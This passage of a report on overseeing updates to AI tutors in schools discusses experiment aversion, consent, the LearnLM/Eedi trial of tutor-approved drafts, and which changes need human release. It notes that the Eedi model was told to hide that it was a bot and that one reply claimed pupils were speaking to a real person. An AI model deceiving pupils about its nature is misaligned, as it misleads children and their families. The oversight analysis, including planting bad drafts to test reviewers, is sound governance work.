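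*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a random choice between a dairy dessert and a peanut one will bother 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The teacher figures fit this explanation. If no one objected to both policies, 40% had a reason to object to the experiment, and fewer than that did.

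Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, tested the explanation by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below whichever policy they liked less. Across the scenarios, 24% of people objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment best. So some people do dislike experiments as such, but researchers disagree about how general this dislike is. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, contest Mazar and colleagues' claim that it is neither general nor robust.

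None of the scenarios Meyer, Heck and their colleagues used involved an AI tutor, but their findings suggest that a lack of complaints is a poor reason to release an update untested. *Terracotta*, a paper on a tool for classroom experiments, observes that a teacher who tries something new is already running an uncontrolled experiment. Pupils can at least ask that teacher about it the next day, which they can't do with a company. Meyer's argument also covers only comparisons in which either version would be acceptable for everyone, so it wouldn't justify another trial of the original GPT Base now that the Turkish results are known.

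Dieffenbach, a researcher interviewed in EdSurge's *Is It Ethical to Run Learning Experiments On Students Without Their Knowledge?* (2021), finds that parents don't want their child in a control group. His lab has offered control groups useful alternatives, such as mathematics classes in a literacy study, and parents always give informed consent. In a trial of an ordinary tutor update, the control group keeps the current tutor, so those pupils lose nothing they already had.

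A reasonable rule would be for schools to send families a yearly notice of the kinds of comparison planned, with a simple way to opt out. Individual consent would be necessary for tests that try to change pupils' attitudes or feelings, withhold help already known to work, or collect new kinds of data. Pearson's test would have needed consent under this rule because its messages were meant to change how students thought about effort. (The law may demand more, as the EU's AI Act does for some real-world tests.)

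### Whether human approval works

The trial of Google's LearnLM model on Eedi's mathematics platform provides some evidence on human approval. It involved 165 students and 17 tutors. The tutors, all qualified teachers, checked every message the model drafted. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that they sent 74.4% of the drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. About 44% of their edits adjusted the pace, typically to let a student who had found the answer move on. With the supervised model, students got the first question on the next topic right 66% of the time, compared with 61% with human tutors alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

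Google and Eedi treat the approval rate as a sign that the model is reliable, but tutors who trusted the model too much would also have approved most of its drafts. The five errors found in drafts that tutors had changed don't show which explanation is right, because they imply about six errors in total if tutors catch 90% of them and about 50 if tutors catch 10%. Researchers could estimate how many errors tutors miss by planting faulty drafts in practice sessions, with adults playing the pupils, and counting how many the tutors send.

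There are hints that tutors both paid attention to the AI's drafts and relied on them. One tutor corrected a single digit in a draft about the highest common factor of 6 and 9. Another said she had become disappointed when she had to work without the AI's suggestions. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors could manage 3.5 chats at once when supervising the AI, compared with 2.3 on their own. Dividing their attention among more chats could well make them less careful. Each supervised chat also took longer, so the estimated number of chats per hour rose only from 35 to 41. At that rate, a tutoring system with 100,000 chats a week would need about 2,400 hours of tutors' time weekly.

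Approving updates is more feasible than approving messages because there are far fewer of them, but the job is different. A tutor checking a message knows what the pupil has just written, sees the reply, and can correct a mistake in the next message. Someone approving an update sees a new rule and some test results, and may not hear about a mistake for weeks. Many of the Eedi tutors' edits responded to a particular pupil's impatience, which a reviewer of updates can't see. The 76% approval rate therefore doesn't show how well people would review updates. Those reviewers need results from delayed tests, results for separate groups, a list of failed attempts, and enough time to read them all. A developer could also check its reviewers by occasionally submitting an update it knows is bad, while blocking its release.

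An update can remove human review. Eedi's pupils had agreed to take part and knew that tutors might use AI, but their screens didn't show when. The model was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, and one of the sample replies for rude pupils reminded them that they were speaking to a real person. Both were defensible while a person approved every message. If a developer removed the approval step without changing the instructions, the reminder would become false.

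### A division of updates by risk

The division below is an inference from the evidence on each component, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Who decides | What may change | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The software, without approval of each change | Difficulty ratings; slip, guess and learning rates | Limits on the effect on practice, measured from September's version; a minimum number of answers; an automatic stop |
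| The software proposes and a person releases | Hints, explanations and problems; the teaching policy; the base model, its instructions and its shared memory | Tests before release, a staged release and a rollback plan |
| People only | The success measure; safety filters; the release gate, including any AI that does the marking; the limits on automatic changes; the amount of human review | A decision separate from the approval of any particular update |

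The first group contains changes whose effect on practice the software can calculate beforehand. People should still be able to lock a value. Liu and Koedinger, for example, would have needed to lock the learning rate they set to fit the school timetable.

The effects of changes in the second group depend on how children or a language model respond, so a change that looks safe can do harm. The third group extends the earlier rule against a tutor revising its own AI judge to cover the other controls on updates. People can also be tempted to loosen these controls, so a developer shouldn't relax a test in the same meeting where it considers an update that has just failed that test.

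Some cases fall between the groups. A bandit algorithm that shifts pupils between two explanations could run automatically if a teacher has approved both and the reward is based on how pupils later answer without help. Software could also withdraw a problem that appears faulty without waiting for approval, since a missing problem usually does less harm than a wrong one. But it would need a cap on withdrawals, or it might remove every problem pupils find hard.

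Waiting for approval delays the benefit of good updates. Suppose a tutor asks 100,000 questions a week and a good update raises the success rate from 60% to 62%. A week's review then means 2,000 fewer correct answers. A bad update that lowers the rate by ten points and goes unnoticed for four weeks means 40,000 fewer. If reviewers catch half of the bad updates, review increases the total number of correct answers when more than one update in eleven is that bad. If bad updates lower the rate by only two points, review helps only when more than a third of updates are bad. A staged release strengthens the case for skipping review, because it limits the damage from a bad update. But an update that teaches a misconception can do harm beyond this calculation, which covers only practice answers.

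### Who approves what

A company that approves its own updates has an interest in releasing them. In *Time for a Pause*, a brief for the National Education Policy Center, Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) propose taking much of the decision away from companies. (Williamson also criticised Pearson's test.) They want schools to stop adopting AI products until effective public oversight exists. They also want each state to set up an independent body to approve the teaching methods and programming of any digital product before schools use it, and periodically afterwards. They argue that without this, students and teachers become involuntary subjects of a giant experiment.

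Such a body would fill a gap, since nobody outside the company now has to approve a tutor's change plan. But if it reviewed each product once a year, a tutor updated monthly would spend most of the year running versions the body had never seen. The body would do better to approve the parts that rarely change: the success measure, the release gate and the limits on automatic changes. A complete pause would share the drawbacks of New York City's moratorium.

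Teachers' support is uncertain. Kenney's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* reports a National Education Union survey in which only 14% of members in English state schools supported the government's plan for AI tutors, 49% disagreed (25% strongly), and 36% had no opinion. Some opponents feared that the tutors would weaken pupils' relationships with teachers, or saw them as a way to save money. But 76% of teachers said they used AI in their daily work, so this isn't a general rejection of AI. The reported results don't cover updates, and union members may differ from other teachers. Still, a scheme that relies on teachers to review material should pay for their time rather than assume they will volunteer.

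The work could be divided as follows:

- **The developer** builds and tests each update, and names the person who releases it. That person's pay shouldn't depend on how many updates go out.
- **The school** decides which automatic changes to accept and when larger ones arrive, so that a new base model doesn't appear the week before exams. Its contract should let it keep the old version until the end of term, except when an update fixes a dangerous fault.
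- **Teachers** review hints and problems in their own subject, a few at a time, and can switch an item off for their class. They shouldn't have to judge statistical tests.
- **An outside auditor**, either the public body or a firm that the developer can't dismiss, compares the success measure with delayed tests each year and rechecks a sample of approved updates.
- **Parents and students** receive notice of major changes, can opt out of experiments, and can ask a person to review a decision that affects a grade or a place in a course. They should also have a say in what counts as success, because a school may value speed more than they do.

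Small developers may struggle to afford this. They could comply most cheaply by updating rarely, which would be only a small loss for a mathematics tutor built on knowledge tracing.

### A difficult update

Suppose the software finds that pupils who see a full worked example after their first mistake do better on the next problem than those who get a small hint. It proposes to show everyone the worked example. This changes the teaching policy, so a person has to release it. Even if the software described the change as a new setting for an existing rule, such as the mastery estimate below which a pupil sees an example, the limit on effects would still stop automatic release, because nearly every pupil's practice would change.

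The update then fails the release gate, which forbids full solutions by default, as England's standards do. The developer's staff think the ban is too strict for beginners, and they may be right. They can't lift it themselves, so they ask the school and the auditor, and in England the Department for Education, to allow a trial. Both versions are ordinary teaching, so a notice and a chance to opt out are enough. The developer randomly assigns 4,400 pupils and gives each an unaided question three weeks later. It also decides beforehand to report results separately for pupils who are new to the topic. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

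| Pupils | Change in unaided success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,400 | +1 point | −1.9 to +3.9 |
| 2,200 new to the topic | +6 points | +1.9 to +10.1 |
| 2,200 who had met it before | −4 points | −8.1 to +0.1 |

The update's average result narrowly passes a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, so an automatic gate that checked only the average would release it to everyone. A person who saw all three rows would release it only to beginners. The evidence that it harms the other pupils is uncertain, but there is no evidence that it helps them.

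Teachers would then check the worked examples, and the school would introduce them at the start of a new topic. The process might take a term, and beginners who studied the topic in the meantime would miss a real improvement. A continuously improving tutor would probably have given them the worked examples within days, but it would also have given them to the pupils who seem to do worse with them. After the release, the software could adjust the mastery estimate below which a pupil counts as a beginner, within the range the trial covered.
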